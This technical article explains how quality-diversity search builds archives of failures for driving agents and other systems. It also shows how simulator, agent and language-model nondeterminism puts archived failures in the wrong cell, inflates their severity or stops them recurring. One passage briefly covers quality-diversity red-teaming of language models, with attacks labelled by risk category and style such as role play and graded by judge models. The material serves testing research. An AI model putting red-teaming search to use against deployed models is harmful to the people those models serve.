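# Noisy behavior descriptors and the reproducibility of archived failures in quality-diversity search

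## How an archive of failures is built, and what it assumes

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that return a collection of answers to a problem instead of the single best one. The answers should each score well and differ from one another along dimensions the user picks beforehand. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) sets out the standard method, MAP-Elites. One of the paper's examples is a search for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight.

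Researchers who test autonomous systems have since used the method to find many different ways a system can fail. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied MAP-Elites to robots that share control with a human operator. They varied the environment and the human's actions together, and MAP-Elites searched the space of scenarios more effectively than random sampling or plain optimization. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *CaDRE*, used a similar method to generate dangerous traffic situations. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, look for scenes that cause failures in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

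A quality-diversity search for failures ends with a grid that holds one failure of each kind. Whether those failures will happen again, and in the same form, depends on how the search filled the grid.

### A search for collisions

Suppose a team wants to know in what ways a driving agent, the software that drives a simulated car, can crash. The agent stays fixed. The search varies the traffic around it: where a second car starts, how fast that car goes, and when it cuts into the agent's lane. One setting of these numbers is a candidate. (The literature mostly writes "solution", which reads oddly when the thing in question is a car crash.)

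Each simulated run yields a fitness, which is the score the search tries to maximize, and a descriptor, which is a short list of numbers describing the type of crash. Here the fitness is a damage score from 0 to 1, with higher values for worse crashes. The team's descriptor has two numbers, impact speed and sideways offset (how far off-center the cars met), and both range from 0 to 1. Dividing each range into ten equal parts gives a grid of 100 cells, and each cell stands for one kind of collision, such as a fast, nearly central one. The candidate with the best recorded fitness in a cell is that cell's elite, and the grid with all its elites is the archive.

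Real studies use similar axes. Huang and colleagues use a grid of 4,000 cells, with axes for how strongly the search disturbed the other car's steering, the time of impact and the angle of impact. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes 968 types of collision by point of impact, relative speed and angle, but uses them to count distinct collisions, not to guide the search.

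MAP-Elites begins with a batch of random candidates, simulates each one and puts it in its cell. After that it repeats one short loop:

1. Pick a parent. The search draws an elite at random from the archive, with no preference for high scores. Say it draws a crash with impact speed 0.47 and offset 0.31.
2. Mutate. It copies the parent and changes the copy a little, so that the second car now cuts in 0.3 seconds earlier.
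3. Simulate the new candidate.
4. Compute fitness and descriptor. The damage score comes out at 0.71, the impact speed at 0.62 and the offset at 0.37.
5. Find the cell, which here covers speeds from 0.6 to 0.7 and offsets from 0.3 to 0.4.
6. Keep or discard. The cell already holds an elite with a damage score of 0.55. The newcomer beats it and takes its place, and the search deletes the old elite.

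If the cell had been empty, the search would have stored the candidate whatever its score. Because the cell was occupied, the search would have discarded the candidate if it had scored 0.50. The parent stays in its own cell either way. Mild scrapes are therefore worth storing, since a small change to one may produce a severe crash of another kind.

Mouret and Clune note that some cells never fill, either because no candidate exists for them or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell in a failure archive is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe from that kind of crash.

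Runs without contact have no impact speed, so they need a separate rule. In the example, the search drops them. Huang and colleagues keep them, use the moment of closest approach in place of the impact, and give a near miss a higher score the closer the cars came. This score can guide the search before it finds its first crash, but it also means that an occupied cell may not contain a collision.

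Many newer searches replace the blind mutation in step 2 with sampling from a probability distribution, which they shift toward the candidates that improved the archive most. Improvement is the new candidate's fitness minus that of the elite already in the cell. The numbers recorded in step 4 then determine both what the archive keeps and where the search samples next.

### One run per candidate

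Step 4 treats the outcome of one run as a fixed property of the candidate. Mouret and Clune's pseudocode simulates each candidate once and writes its descriptor and performance as functions of the candidate alone. Recent texts such as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) keep this notation. A function gives the same output for the same input, so a second run would add no information. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) make explicit the assumption that evaluating a candidate again would give the same fitness and descriptor.

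Sometimes the hypothesis is harmless. Huang and colleagues also simulate each candidate once, but in a lightweight simulator with a simple model of vehicle motion and a rule-based driver. If nothing in this set-up is random, one run per candidate is enough.

Larger driving simulators can give different results when the same scenario is repeated. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call deterministic execution a key assumption of simulation-based testing, but it can fail for several reasons. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, with the same seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 (higher is better). They matched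 exactly up to a collision and then diverged in the physics engine.

In the running example, if runs are identical until first contact, impact speed and offset would repeat because they are measured at that instant, and only the damage score would vary. This is only one scenario, though, and if runs diverge before contact, the descriptor will vary too.

The obvious remedy is to run each candidate several times. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) says that evaluation needs multiple trials whenever the agent or its environment behaves randomly, and that this can be slow. He also argues that precision matters little early on, since better candidates will replace most of the first ones. This is reasonable for entries that do get replaced, but less so for an elite whose score came out too high, because that score protects it from replacement.

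Zhao and colleagues run each environment four times. Their fitness is the share of runs in which the robot fails, and they average the descriptor over all four. Four runs still give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the robot's true failure rate in an environment is 0.5 and the runs are independent, the recorded rate will be 0.5 only three times in eight, and 0.75 a quarter of the time.

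### Fitness and descriptor as distributions

Flageat and Cully proposed a formulation that drops the one-run assumption, and they named it Uncertain Quality-Diversity. A candidate $i$ no longer has a fitness and a descriptor. It has a distribution over possible values of each, and every run draws from them:

$$f_i \sim \mathcal{D}_{f_i}, \qquad d_i \sim \mathcal{D}_{d_i}$$

Ordinary quality-diversity search looks for the archive $A$ with the largest QD-Score, which is the sum of the fitness values of all its elites, on condition that each elite's descriptor lies in the cell that holds it:

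$$\max_{A} \sum_{i \in A} f_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_i \in \text{cell}_i \ \text{ for all } i \in A$$

The uncertain version puts expected values, that is, long-run averages over many runs, in both places:

$$\max_{A} \sum_{i \in A} \mathbb{E}[f_i] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d_i] \in \text{cell}_i \ \text{ for all } i \in A$$

The first problem, ordinary quality-diversity search, is the special case of the second in which the distributions have no spread.

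The difference is easy to see on the crash from the loop above. Suppose the team runs the same candidate four more times.

| Run | Impact speed | Sideways offset | Damage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (during the search) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

MAP-Elites used only the first row. It stored the candidate among the crashes with speeds of 0.6 to 0.7, with a damage score of 0.71. The averages place the candidate one cell lower on the speed axis, with a damage score of 0.47. Five runs give only a rough estimate of an expected value, but they are enough to make the original placement look doubtful. MAP-Elites also discarded the elite with a score of 0.55, which may well have belonged in the higher-speed cell.

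Only two of the five runs fell in the cell containing the averages. An average can even fall in a cell that no run reaches, which is one reason to be careful with expected values when studying failures.

### Wrong cell, overstated severity, no recurrence

An archived failure can mislead its reader in three separate ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they do different damage.

An archived failure can sit in the wrong cell, where the agent does crash but not in the way the cell represents. The archive then shows a kind of failure that the agent may not have, and the misplaced entry can push out a real one. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a legged robot. Because of a faulty reading, the search stores a four-legged gait under "three legs". No real three-legged gait can match its speed, so the search discards them all, and the final collection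 has no three-legged walker.

An archived failure can be the right kind of crash but have its severity overstated, because the recorded damage came from an unusually bad run. A team that repairs the worst failures first will start with the wrong ones, and the archive's QD-Score will be too high. The same error occurs in robotics when a sensor glitch makes a slow controller look like the fastest.

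Or the failure may not recur. The scenario produced a crash once, but the agent then completes twenty new runs without crashing. An engineer studying the crash has little beyond the log of the original run. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) regard sources of nondeterminism as generally unknown and hard to control, and conclude that these sources make the failing tests from automated search unreliable.

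These errors can occur together or alone. The candidate in the table crashed in all five runs, so the failure recurs, but its cell is doubtful and its severity is overstated. Another scenario might crash in only one run out of fifty, but with the same impact, speed and damage each time. The archive would have its cell and severity right, but someone who reran the scenario would usually see no crash.

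The Uncertain Quality-Diversity objective captures placement through the expected descriptor and severity through the expected fitness, but it has no separate term for recurrence. If runs without a crash count as zero damage, the rarity of a crash only lowers the average damage, and the runs without a crash still have no descriptor unless the team invents one.

### From robot controllers to test scenarios

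Most work on uncertain quality-diversity evolves robot controllers rather than searching for failures. Flageat and Cully tested their algorithms on a robot arm, a six-legged robot and two simulated walkers, and Flageat and colleagues used tasks of the same type. *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues, 2026) opens with automated failure discovery, but its experiments use a planar arm and two locomotion tasks. An exception is *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), which deals with the randomness of language models. It keeps three evaluations per archive entry, compares entries by their median fitness and re-evaluates a tenth of the elites in every generation.

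A good deal of this carries over to failure search. In the formulation that Nikolaidis gives, the agent's policy is fixed, the candidate is a set of scenario parameters, and the fitness can be the negative of the agent's performance. The loop and the two objectives above stay as they are. So does the pull toward flattering results, except that a "lucky" evaluation is now one in which the agent did unusually badly. (Sorokin and colleagues minimize their fitness, so in their work the suspicious values are the unusually low ones.)

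The numerical results are harder to transfer to traffic scenarios, partly because a scenario cannot correct for noise as a controller can. A controller that senses its own state can adjust for a bad starting position. Flageat and Cully point out that some gaits cope better than others; a hopping robot, for example, is more likely to fall if the wrong leg starts too high. A search over controllers can therefore favor steadier ones. A search over scenarios cannot change the agent, so it can at best find situations in which the agent reacts the same way each time. The number of such situations has to be measured for a given agent and cannot be inferred from experiments on arms and walkers.

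The consequences of error differ too. Someone building a repertoire of gaits wants dependable ones and loses little by discarding an erratic one, but for a safety team an erratic crash may be the most important thing in the archive. Missing a dangerous scenario is also a more serious mistake for the safety team. If the scenario happens to look mild on its only run, the search discards it, and rerunning the archive afterward cannot recover it.

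## Where the variation between runs comes from

Two runs of the same candidate can differ because testers built randomness into the test, or because the software does not execute in exactly the same way twice. Osikowicz and colleagues call the first intentional nondeterminism and the second unintentional nondeterminism. Fixing the random seed makes the intentional randomness repeat, but it does not stop a simulator's threads from finishing in a different order each time.

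*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes two systems whose runs vary for different reasons. One is an elevator dispatcher from the company Orona. The simulated building is deterministic, but the dispatcher assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random choices. The other is a small wheeled robot. Its variation comes mainly from the platform: the physics engine, message delays between software components, and the varying time its neural network takes to process an image. In both systems, the same test input can produce different trajectories and sometimes a different verdict.

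### Randomness that testers put in

In the crash example, deliberate randomness could enter at several points. A random starting state moves the second car a little, so the two runs differ from the start. Random traffic can change a run later. For example, a background driver may brake in one run and not in the next, which changes the gap that the second car cuts into. Sensor noise changes only what the agent perceives. If the simulated laser scanner drops a few weak reflections, the agent may detect the second car one frame later and brake later. The agent may also draw its actions from a probability distribution, so it can steer differently in an identical situation.

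Testers include this randomness for good reason, since real sensors and drivers vary. Osikowicz and colleagues ask only that explicit seeds control it. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so if everything else repeats too, the scanner drops the same points and the background drivers make the same choices.

Fixing the seed limits what a rerun can show, because every rerun repeats the same sample of the randomness the testers added. If a crash happens only when the scanner misses the second car at one particular moment, it may recur in every rerun with the original seed and almost never with other seeds. Testers can therefore use the original seed to check whether the software behaves the same way each time, but they need new seeds to learn whether the failure survives ordinary variation in sensors and traffic.

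### Why the same seed can give a different run

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which was built for games, where speed and smooth graphics matter more than repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews how such an engine can behave differently from one run to the next.

Thread scheduling is probably the most important source of variation. A simulator divides its work among threads, and the operating system decides when each thread runs, partly according to what else the machine is doing. If the traffic module reads the agent's position before a physics update in one run and after it in the next, the position it uses in the first run is one step old. Scheduling can cause variation even when the seed is fixed, because two simulated drivers that draw random numbers from the same sequence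 get each other's numbers if they draw in the opposite order.

Floating-point arithmetic, the computer's way of handling decimals, contributes more indirectly. The machine rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues list this among the likely causes of nondeterminism. Chance and colleagues object that rounding errors are repeatable, since the same program on the same hardware, with the same settings and order of execution, makes the same errors every time. The objection seems right, because rounding makes runs differ only when something else, usually parallel processing, changes the order of operations.

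Wall-clock timing can change a run because many games set the length of each physics time step by how long the previous frame took to draw. A busy machine then takes longer steps and computes a slightly different path. Testers can fix the step length and use a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the agent before advancing. But any code that reads the computer's clock instead of the simulated clock can reintroduce the variation.

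Finally, runs can vary because of initialization, when the simulator loads the map, places the vehicles and starts the sensors before the first step. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) found that the environment in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, did not initialize properly when they followed the official instructions and ran several scenarios in sequence. After they re-initialized it explicitly before each scenario, every trajectory repeated.

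Most of these differences start out far too small to see. What becomes of them depends on the system. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on chaotic control policies, compared pairs of simulated robots that started 0.0001 units apart under the same trained policy. In the walking and running tasks the gap $\delta$ grew exponentially,

$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

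where $\delta_0$ is the initial gap and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is its growth rate. In some other tasks the two trajectories came back together. With exponential growth, the size of the first error hardly matters. If the gap doubles every 0.2 seconds, a difference of $10^{-13}$ meters, about what rounding might leave, reaches a centimeter in a little over seven seconds. Traffic also contains sudden branches: a car either gets into a gap or does not, and a few centimeters can decide which.

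### How far simulated cars drift

Chance and colleagues measured this drift in CARLA with no driving agent. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints through six short scenes at a T-junction, and the team ran each scene 1,000 times. They computed the standard deviation of each car's and pedestrian's position at each moment, then reported the largest value in the scene.

A scene with only two pedestrians repeated to within a trillionth of a meter. The deviation between runs reached 3 cm when two cars passed without touching, 31 cm when two cars collided, and 59 cm when a car hit a pedestrian. These are the largest values across all levels of machine load, which the team raised artificially from 0 to 95%. At loads of 75% or less, and excluding everything after a collision, the deviation stayed under 1 cm in all six scenes. Giving the simulator a higher operating system priority reduced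 the variation under heavy load but did not remove it, which suggests that scheduling is one cause among others.

After a collision, runs were no longer repeatable, even at low load. In one scene, a car that was not involved in the crash began to diverge between runs about five seconds later.

This result suggests that impact speed and sideways offset are fairly dependable descriptors for the crash archive, but a descriptor measured after first contact, such as the number of further vehicles hit, would be much less dependable. The result is limited because the cars followed a fixed path, whereas a driving agent reacts to what it perceives and can amplify a small difference. Load is also a problem for a search that runs many copies of the simulator on one machine. If the team later reruns the archive on a lightly loaded machine, the runs may agree better than they would have during the search.

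A small number of reruns can miss rare deviations. In a preliminary test for these experiments, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, ten reruns have only a 3% chance of including a deviation that large.

### From drift to different outcomes

A difference of a few centimeters matters only if it changes the test result. Osikowicz and colleagues looked at both the small differences and the test results. In CARLA, they used the 220 scenarios of the Bench2Drive benchmark, each a route of about 150 meters with one dangerous event, such as a car cutting in. The driving agent was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and laser data into steering, throttle and braking.

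The execution trace of a run is a list of what the agent observed and did, $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots$, with one observation and one action per time step. To compare two traces, the team took the cosine similarity of each pair of matching elements, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplied the results:

$$S(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\prod_{k=1}^{2n}\frac{\cos(e^1_k,e^2_k)+1}{2}$$

In CARLA, average similarity fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. This figure exaggerates the mismatch between runs, because similarity is a product and small mismatches compound. At 20 steps per second, 12 seconds contain 480 elements (two per step), so an average match of 99.5% per element gives a similarity of about 10%.

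In MetaDrive, with a simpler agent and different scenarios, similarity was still 95.4% after 120 seconds. Of 1,500 scenarios, 1,429 (95.3%) showed no divergence at all, so this average probably does not describe a typical scenario. It is consistent with runs having almost nothing in common by the end in the few scenarios that did diverge.

The team then located the first element at which two traces differed. A trace starts with an observation, so observations occupy the odd positions and actions the even ones. A first difference at an odd position therefore points to the simulator, and at an even position to the agent. (The paper's explanatory list has odd and even the wrong way round, but its definition of a trace and its reported results follow the rule given here.)

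All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, or about 0.15 seconds. In MetaDrive, 58 of the 71 diverging scenarios did so at the first or second observation, and in nine the first difference was in the agent's action. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that initialization is the main cause. The timing makes this plausible, but they did not trace the fault to specific code. Differences in the second or third observation also appear only after the simulation has started running.

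To see how often the outcome changed, they ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times and counted violations of each safety rule. A scenario was flaky if its counts differed between runs. Of the 220 scenarios, 96 (43.6%) were flaky, and 46 of those produced three or more different sets of counts. The other 124 scenarios gave the same counts every time, even though their traces diverged. In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

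Violation counts varied far more for two rules than for the rest. The standard deviation over ten runs, averaged over the 96 flaky scenarios, was 0.47 for failures to maintain a minimum speed and 0.32 for collisions with other vehicles. It was below 0.1 for every other rule.

Some of the collisions changed in ways that matter for an archive. In one cut-in scenario, a background car sometimes accelerated past the agent before changing lanes, causing a severe crash that stopped the agent. In another replay, the car was still behind the agent when it changed lanes, and the two touched at a lower relative speed, so the agent recovered and finished the route. With impact speed as an axis, these two runs could easily land in different cells.

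Other collision counts may reflect faulty counting, since the CARLA version has a known collision-detection problem. The 2025 study by Osikowicz and colleagues includes a clear case from an older version. The agent drove through a street barrier in every run, on a path that looked the same each time, but CARLA reported between zero and five collisions. A descriptor based on that count would place the candidate in different grid cells even though the driving had not changed.

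### Soft and hard flakiness

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, separate changes in a score from changes in a verdict. For a test $i$ with fitness values $f_1, \dots, f_n$ from $n$ runs, soft flakiness is the spread of those values:

$$SF_i = \max(f_1,\dots,f_n) - \min(f_1,\dots,f_n)$$

A test is hard flaky if at least one run has a fitness above the pass/fail threshold and at least one has a fitness at or below it. (In their work a lower fitness means a worse violation.)

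The five runs of the crash candidate in the previous section had damage scores between 0.38 and 0.71, which gives a soft flakiness of 0.33. The agent crashed every time, so the test is not hard flaky if any crash counts as a failure. The impact speeds fell in three different cells, but neither measure captures this variation. Soft flakiness reflects uncertainty about how severe a failure is, and hard flakiness reflects uncertainty about whether it recurs, so variation in the descriptor needs a separate measure.

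Amini and colleagues applied the definitions to five set-ups and ran each test ten times. They generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up except the one with Transfuser, where slow simulations limited them to 100. Four set-ups had separate fitness functions for lane keeping, distance to other vehicles, distance to static objects and reaching the destination. The table gives the figure for the worst-affected fitness function in each set-up. A test counts as soft flaky if its spread exceeds 5% of the largest spread for that fitness function in that set-up.

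| Simulator and driving system | Surroundings | Soft flaky | Hard flaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | town junction with traffic | 65% | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | town junction with traffic | 23% | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | town junction with traffic | 98% | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | town junction with traffic | 68% | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | empty single-lane road | 13% | 1% |

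The paper's introduction reports soft flakiness in 4% to 68% of tests and hard flakiness in 1% to 74%. The detailed results for Transfuser go higher, up to the 98% in the table. The 98% figure is for distance to the destination, and none of those tests changed its verdict. That distance never varied by more than 0.08 units, so a spread of just over 0.004 was enough to count as flaky.

In BeamNG, by contrast, 744 of 1,000 tests changed their verdict on distance to other vehicles, although only 462 had a spread above the 5% mark. At least 282 tests therefore switched between pass and fail on a small change in fitness, because their values lay close to the threshold. Very little noise can likewise move a candidate near the border of a cell into the neighboring cell.

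The variation occurred even though Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds they could find, set CARLA's traffic manager to its deterministic mode, and ran both simulators synchronously. They also detected no nondeterminism in the neural networks of Pylot and Transfuser during inference, so they attribute the variation to the simulators and to the timing between simulator and driving system. One suspected source is the white noise that both simulators deliberately add to every camera frame to make the images more realistic, which can also change the outcome of a repeated test.

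Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 flaky tests to check whether the runs were broken and could be discarded. Only one test had a run that broke basic physics, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. In most of the others, the runs looked normal and differed slightly, for instance in whether the car hit another vehicle. These runs may show real failures of the driving system, and keeping the worst of ten runs revealed more of them.

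### Why the rates differ

The published rates run from almost zero to three tests in four, and much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Osikowicz and colleagues call a scenario flaky if any violation count changes, so one collision in one run and two in the next is enough. Amini and colleagues would count both runs as failures, so the test would not be hard flaky. Checking more rules also creates more chances for results to differ between runs. The two CARLA studies by the Sheffield group found rates of 31.3% (40 of 128 scenarios) and 43.6%, but the earlier one checked eight rules and the later one at least eleven. They also used different versions of CARLA, and the later benchmark puts a dangerous event on every short route.

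The group's two MetaDrive results, 0 flaky scenarios in 200 and 3 in 1,000, hardly conflict. If 3 in 1,000 scenarios are flaky, a sample of 200 would contain none more than half the time.

Two of the set-ups used by Amini and colleagues allow a closer comparison because both run BeamNG with the same autopilot. For lane keeping, 67% of tests in town were hard flaky, compared with 1% on the empty road, though the two set-ups compute that fitness slightly differently. Other vehicles seem to cause much of the flakiness.

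The driving system also affects flakiness. In CARLA, on the same kind of tests, 1% were hard flaky for lane keeping with Pylot and 40% with Transfuser. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller evens out small errors from its networks, while Transfuser's single network passes such errors on. They also conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but this is harder to accept because each simulator ran its own autopilot, so the difference could come from the simulator or the autopilot.

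A team therefore cannot apply a published rate to its own archive. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. This is a sensible check on the simulator, but it may understate how much runs vary in an archive, because many random scenarios are uneventful, while a search for failures collects situations where the agent only just fails.

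### Agents built on language models

Many agents under test are now language models, which add variation of their own. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, normally drawing each one at random from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how spread out that distribution is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

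In practice, the same prompt often does not produce the same output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why the output can depend on whether the server processes a prompt alone or in a batch with others. The shape of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then changes the last digits of the token scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that higher numerical precision makes such changes rarer but does not guarantee identical outputs.

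As in a driving simulator, rounding makes the result depend on the order of the arithmetic, and something outside the test changes that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes an argument from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation can be fully deterministic for a given batch of requests, but users cannot control whose requests share their batch. A seed fixes the random draws, but repeating the arithmetic also requires deterministic low-level routines and a server whose results do not depend on the batch.

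*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the combined effect on coding agents in 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. The runs covered three models and two software frameworks, with ten repeats of each configuration. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst repeat. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

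Totals like these hide most of the change in individual tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that in five attempts at each task, the agent DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1 would succeed at least once on 52.9% of tasks and all five times on 15.5%. It would therefore both succeed and fail on 37.4% of tasks, which is the relevant figure for an archive because an archive stores individual cases.

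### When a model assigns the descriptor

A simulator outputs impact speed directly, but the kind of harmful answer a chatbot gave has to be classified. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), which searches for prompts that make language models misbehave, describes each attack by a risk category, such as violent crimes, and an attack style, such as role play. Searches of this type commonly use a second model as a judge to assign the labels. The descriptor can then change between runs because the tested model answered differently or because the judge labeled the same answer differently.

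In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 settings. At temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, 5% to 12% still received more than one. For one model, Qwen 2.5, Larsen attributed at least 9 of 81 such changes to the judge alone.

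Studies of judges themselves give mixed results:

- Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that task. He had picked closely matched answers and varied their order, so some of this reflects hard choices and a preference for the answer shown first.
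- *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found low self-consistency under identical prompts and settings. Newer and larger models did better but often still fell short of the usual standards for reliability.
- *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) tested a current model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking, on category labels. Repeated runs agreed with a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
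- *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) looks more reassuring. At temperature 0, the standard deviation of its accuracy scores over five runs never exceeded 0.008. But overall accuracy can stay constant while individual labels change in both directions, and a cell depends on the individual label.

A judge can give the same label on every run and be wrong each time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that high consistency between repeated tests often hides a severe bias toward answers in a certain position. An archive labeled by such a judge would look stable across reruns even where its labels were wrong.

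A small error in a measurement such as impact speed usually moves a crash to a neighboring cell, which stands for a similar crash. Risk categories have no order, so label noise can move an attack from violent crimes to an unrelated category. A team can easily isolate the judge's share of the variation by saving the tested model's answer and having the judge label it again, without rerunning the agent.

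## How a noisy result ends up in the wrong cell and stays there

Because MAP-Elites evaluates each candidate on a single run, noise can put a candidate in the wrong cell or let it replace a better solution. A short calculation gives the rate of placement errors. Scoring errors are harder to deal with because they do not average out. The search keeps scores that came out too high and discards those that came out too low.

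### The chance of landing in the right cell

Suppose one axis of the grid is divided into cells of width $w$, and the descriptors from repeated runs of a candidate follow a normal distribution around their expected value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) ran one controller for a simulated drone swarm 1,000 times and found that its descriptors mostly varied in roughly this way.

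Only the ratio $r = w/\sigma$ matters. A candidate whose expected descriptor lies at the exact center of a cell lands in that cell unless noise moves it by more than half the cell's width. Its chance is

$$P_{\text{center}} = 2\Phi(r/2) - 1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

Most candidates are not at the center, and one right beside a border lands on the wrong side about half the time, however small the noise. To cover every case, let $x$ be the distance from the cell's lower edge to the expected descriptor, treat all positions as equally likely, and average:

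$$P = \frac{1}{w}\int_0^w \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{w-x}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-x}{\sigma}\right)\right] dx = 2\Phi(r) - 1 - \frac{2}{r}\bigl(\varphi(0) - \varphi(r)\bigr)$$

The bracketed term is the probability that a candidate at $x$ stays between the cell's two edges. Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and the result follows because the integral of $\Phi(z)$ is $z\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)$.

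The crash archive has cells 0.1 wide. If impact speed and sideways offset both vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, then $r = 2$. On one axis, a crash at the center of its cell has a 0.68 chance of landing within that cell's bounds, and the average crash has a 0.61 chance. If the errors on the two axes are independent, the average chance of landing in the correct cell is 0.61 squared, or 0.37, so MAP-Elites would put nearly two in three crashes into the wrong cell.

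Averaging $N$ runs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. With four runs per crash, $r$ rises to 4, and the chance of choosing the right cell rises to 0.80 on one axis and 0.64 on both. Once $r$ is large, the error rate per axis is close to $0.8/r$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. A 0.90 chance on both axes would take about 60 runs per crash. The remaining errors come from crashes near a border, where even a precise estimate can fall on the wrong side.

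The choice of grid has a similar effect. The table gives the average chance of correct placement, with noise fixed at 0.05 and one run per crash.

| Cells per axis | Cell width | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Doubling the resolution to 20 cells per axis makes the archive look more detailed, but only one crash in seven is then in the correct cell. Adding a third, equally noisy axis to the original grid lowers the chance of correct placement to 23%. A less noisy axis causes fewer errors. In the five runs of the example crash, impact speed varied by about 0.06 but offset by only 0.016, and with that little noise, a crash would land in the correct interval on the offset axis 87% of the time.

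Most of these errors are small. At $r = 2$ on two axes, about 98% of runs land in the right cell or one that touches it, and someone reading the archive may not mind if a crash is one speed band too high. The same error matters more during the search, which compares a candidate only with the elite of the cell where it landed.

Experiments have found similar error rates. In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added Gaussian noise to three test tasks with grids of about 10,000 cells. With one run per candidate, MAP-Elites had fewer than 20% of its elites in the right cell. The paper gives the descriptor noise as N(0, 0.01) without stating whether 0.01 is the variance or the standard deviation, so an exact comparison is impossible. If it is the standard deviation, and each axis runs from 0 to 1 in 100 cells, the formula puts 14% of elites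 in the right cell.

The formula works poorly when behavior branches, such as when the second car sometimes cuts in ahead of the agent and sometimes behind it. The descriptor values then form two clusters, and a single run may land several cells from the average.

### Why the recorded best is too good

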